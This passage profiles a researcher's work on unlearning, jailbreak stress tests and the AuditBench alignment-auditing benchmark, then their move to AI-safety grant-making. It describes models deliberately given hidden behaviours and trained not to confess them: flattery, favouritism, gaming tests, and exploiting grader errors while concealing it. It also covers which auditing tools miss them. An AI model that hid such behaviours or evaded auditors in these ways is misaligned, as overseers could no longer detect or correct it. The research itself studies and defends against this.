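Ewart was also the fourth of five authors on *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which took a different approach by using interpretability to decide which parts of a model to change. Earlier research had suggested that some layers of a model look up a fact and later layers turn it into an answer. Many editing methods mainly change the later layers, because those affect the output most directly. The team changed only the lookup layers.

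In one experiment, the team edited models to give the wrong sport for certain athletes. They then retrained the models on the correct sports for half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. Models with edited lookup layers recovered about 20% of the lost knowledge, compared with up to 63% for the alternatives. This is promising, but it comes from a single task. On the others, relearning was too easy or too hard to tell the methods apart.

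Newer tests show that how well unlearning seems to work depends heavily on the attack. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, compared several methods on Llama 3. Two of them, RMU and SimNPO, looked equally good at first, with accuracy of about 25% and 26% on dangerous biology questions. Under the most effective of several jailbreaks, accuracy rose only to 28% with RMU but to 60% with SimNPO. However, RMU had also reduced accuracy on harmless questions about closely related biology from 100% to 26%.

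In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for unlearning. They count knowledge as truly forgotten only if the model is equivalent to one that never trained on it, and none of the types of method they reviewed achieved this. They think dangerous knowledge and backdoors both call for this standard because a determined attacker may have access to the model's weights. Suppressing the knowledge can still be enough against casual users who can only send prompts.

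## Alignment auditing at Anthropic and the move to grant-making

Ewart worked on alignment auditing in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which gives outside researchers funding and mentorship. Alignment auditing means investigating a model to find hidden or unintended behaviour, usually without knowing in advance what that behaviour is. In the 2024 backdoor experiments, Ewart's team knew roughly what kind of harm they wanted to remove, but a developer checking a new model before release often knows much less.

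Ewart's cohort is unknown, but the fellowship probably covered at least part of autumn 2025. The experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, and Ewart started at Coefficient Giving the following January. However, the team may have run some of the experiments after Ewart left.

Abhay Sheshadri, one of Ewart's co-authors on latent adversarial training, led the project. Kai Fronsdal and Isha Gupta were also fellows, and Samuel Bowman, Sara Price, Samuel Marks and Rowan Wang worked at Anthropic. Unlike the 2024 paper, *AuditBench* has no contributions statement, so Ewart's place as second author is the only indication of their share of the work.

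### From a game to a benchmark

To test an auditing method, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. Marks and others at Anthropic built one in 2025 and asked four teams of people, who didn't know what the hidden behaviour was, to investigate it. The model exploited errors in the automated grader that developers use in training, and concealed that it was doing so. Three of the teams discovered this.

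People who have learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out. Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. But researchers still had only a handful of suitable models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of the model from the game. *AuditBench* added 56 more models a few months later.

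### The 56 models

Each model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that plays PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

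The team trained each behaviour into Llama in two ways. They fine-tuned one set of models on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Although this stage of training included only descriptions of the behaviour, the models in the second set still showed it when told that they were PRISM-4.

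Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made an audit too easy. In Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 figures, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. The 9% is more surprising, because nobody had described the behaviour to those models. The team trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, and the more effective one reduced both rates to about 2% or less. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

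### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its instructions are to find a behaviour planted in PRISM-4. It can always chat with the model and set the model's standing instructions, and in twelve of the thirteen set-ups it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them matches the real behaviour. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each model in each set-up, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

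| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | Makes the model continue an answer whose first words the investigator has written |
| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message instead of its own |
| Text completion | Has the model continue plain text outside any conversation |
| Petri | Supplies the 50 most worrying conversations from a separate automated audit |
| Steering (two versions) | Shows the model's normal answer beside one it gives while the tool adds a fixed direction to its activations |
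| Sparse autoencoder | Lists the features that are active on 50 standard questions |
| Logit lens | Turns activations from a middle layer into early guesses at the next word |
| Activation oracle | Uses another model to describe activations in words |

The last four need access to the model's internals. For the first three, the team also built "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, tries them all and returns the results to the investigator.

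### What worked

The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, out of 896 runs each. The scaffolded tools did best overall.

How the team had trained the model made an even larger difference. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. A researcher who tested a new tool only on the easiest models could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

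The investigator doesn't need a confession if it can see the behaviour, which helps explain a success rate as high as 35.5% against models that rarely confess. A model that flatters everyone, for example, does so in its ordinary answers. In the comments on Sheshadri and colleagues' forum post, a reader who had spoken to the team gave two further reasons: training against confession had worked well for some behaviours and not at all for others, and ten guesses made success fairly easy.

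Scaffolded user sampling helped the investigator with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. In ordinary chat, the investigator rarely had reason to mention Anthropic, so it rarely saw the behaviour. The tool had the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried users from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. In the March version, this worked in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in all 16 on one trained on conversations. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped.

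Sparse autoencoders, the subject of Ewart's first paper, helped little overall. On one behaviour they raised success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but other tools reached 14 or 15. The team used autoencoders that the company Goodfire had made for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. These may lack features for behaviour added to the model later, so autoencoders made for the altered models might do better.

One reader of the forum post called the results "a meaningful negative update" on interpretability for auditing. The team had trained the models to resist questioning but not inspection of their activations, so this reader had expected interpretability tools to outperform the others. Another reader agreed in part but thought the results were mainly evidence against the current tools, since researchers had explored only a small part of what might be possible. The second view seems fairer, because the benchmark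 tested four interpretability techniques and one of them, the activation oracle, was much more useful than the autoencoders on some behaviours.

### Why a good tool may not help

The team also tested each tool without the investigator by running it on a fixed set of prompts and having a model judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the investigator's results, which the team called the "tool-to-agent gap". Sheshadri and colleagues gave three explanations for it.

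Sometimes the investigator used the tool poorly. It typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat, even when instructed to use the tool often. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helps here because the helper model produces many varied prompts at once.

Extra tools can also distract the investigator, and on the hardest models they often made its results worse. When one version of steering pushed models towards honesty, they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. With Petri, it found the behaviours that appeared in the supplied conversations but missed others that it would normally have found by chatting.

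Finally, the investigator may see a clue and not work out what it means. One model had learned to write code that passes specific tests without solving the underlying problem. The autoencoder listed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the investigator only asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the model was cheating on tests.

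This third problem also affects how researchers should interpret the automated scores from 2023. A person or model that already knows the answer can easily see that a feature is relevant, but an auditor has to pick it out from a long list and then form the right theory about it. The team thought the gap might narrow as agents improve, and the model they used, Haiku 4.5, was small even then.

### The corrected version

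The versions of *AuditBench* from February and March 2026 list eight authors, and a later one lists eleven. The main results above come from the later version, which corrected a mistake in the training data.

The mistake affected the models with the stronger training against confession. On average, 11.2% of their training examples taught the model to imitate a user's message instead of an assistant's answer. As a result, some models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. The team found this in about a fifth of the 11,060 investigation transcripts they scanned. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst model, a targeted test flagged 66.3% of responses before the correction and 0.6% afterwards, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

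| | March 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 8 | 11 |
| Success with ordinary chat | About 37% | 35.5% |
| Success with the best tool | Above 50% | 58.0% |
| Example where autoencoders helped | From 0 to 3 of 16 runs | From 1 to 8 of 16 runs |

The main conclusions still held. The mistake could have mattered a good deal, though, because the user-sampling tool is used to find messages that a model writes in the user's role. A faulty model might have produced the same clues in ordinary chat.

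The team also checked three of the retrained models for other side effects. On average, the models kept 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests. They sometimes went off topic or made up facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4.

### Limits and later use

The most important limitation is that the team planted the behaviours deliberately. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly recognisable part of a model's activations. Problems that emerge gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. The main results also come from a single base model, Llama, which kept its own faults, so an investigator could find a real problem and get no credit for it. The team thought further work on the tools would probably improve the results.

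Other researchers quickly took up the benchmark. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new research, made it paper of the month. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to train models to report behaviour they have learned. The *AuditBench* investigator did better with this tool than with any earlier one. The approach is unusual because it gets the model to describe its own behaviour after the original team had trained it not to.

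*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of test, but warns that results can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the model. It also leaves open whether a tool that finds planted behaviour would find behaviour that arose naturally.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reported a more basic problem: of the 13 smaller *AuditBench* models the researchers planned to use, based on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, only 7 passed a check that they behaved as described. Under conditions set in advance, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the ordinary Qwen model, by at least 20 percentage points after allowing for chance.

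This doesn't contradict *AuditBench*, which reported that all 56 Llama models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the original model did. That is a weaker test, and the Llama models are larger. But if a model rarely shows its hidden behaviour, an investigator's failure to find it is weak evidence about the tools. Anyone using the smaller models should probably run a similar check first.

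### Coefficient Giving

In January 2026 Ewart moved from doing research to helping fund it at Coefficient Giving. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the organisation had paid for part of the latent adversarial training project that Ewart worked on.

Ewart's team makes grants for technical AI safety, which covers research on AI systems themselves rather than law or policy. A programme associate at a foundation typically helps find promising projects, assess applications and follow up on grants. Coefficient Giving lists Ewart's title but doesn't describe their duties, so it's unclear how much say they have over which projects get money.

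Ewart has continued to comment on LessWrong, including on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI launched in late 2025 to combine results from many benchmarks into one number. Ewart thought the index "might be biased away from the ways that Claude is good". When Epoch applied principal component analysis to its benchmark scores, the first component, along which the scores varied most, corresponded to general capability. The second was so characteristic of Anthropic's models that Epoch called it "claudiness". Ewart argued that a single number would leave out most of this second component and so underrate Claude.

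The first half of the argument is sound, but the second needs another assumption. Suppose one model scores 80 on coding and 60 on mathematics, and another scores 60 and 80. An index that averages the two gives both models 70. This hides both the first model's strength in coding and its weakness in mathematics, so it underrates that model only if coding deserves more weight than the index gives it. Similarly, the index is unfair to Claude only if the tasks Claude does best deserve more weight. Ewart made the argument tentatively and credited a discussion with Jake Mendel.

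Ewart's LessWrong profile also includes a line, most likely quoted from another user, that places most of the risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) in models "significantly smarter than our current ones". The next line, "Why is this your intuition?", is probably Ewart asking that user to explain, so the profile is not good evidence that Ewart holds this view.
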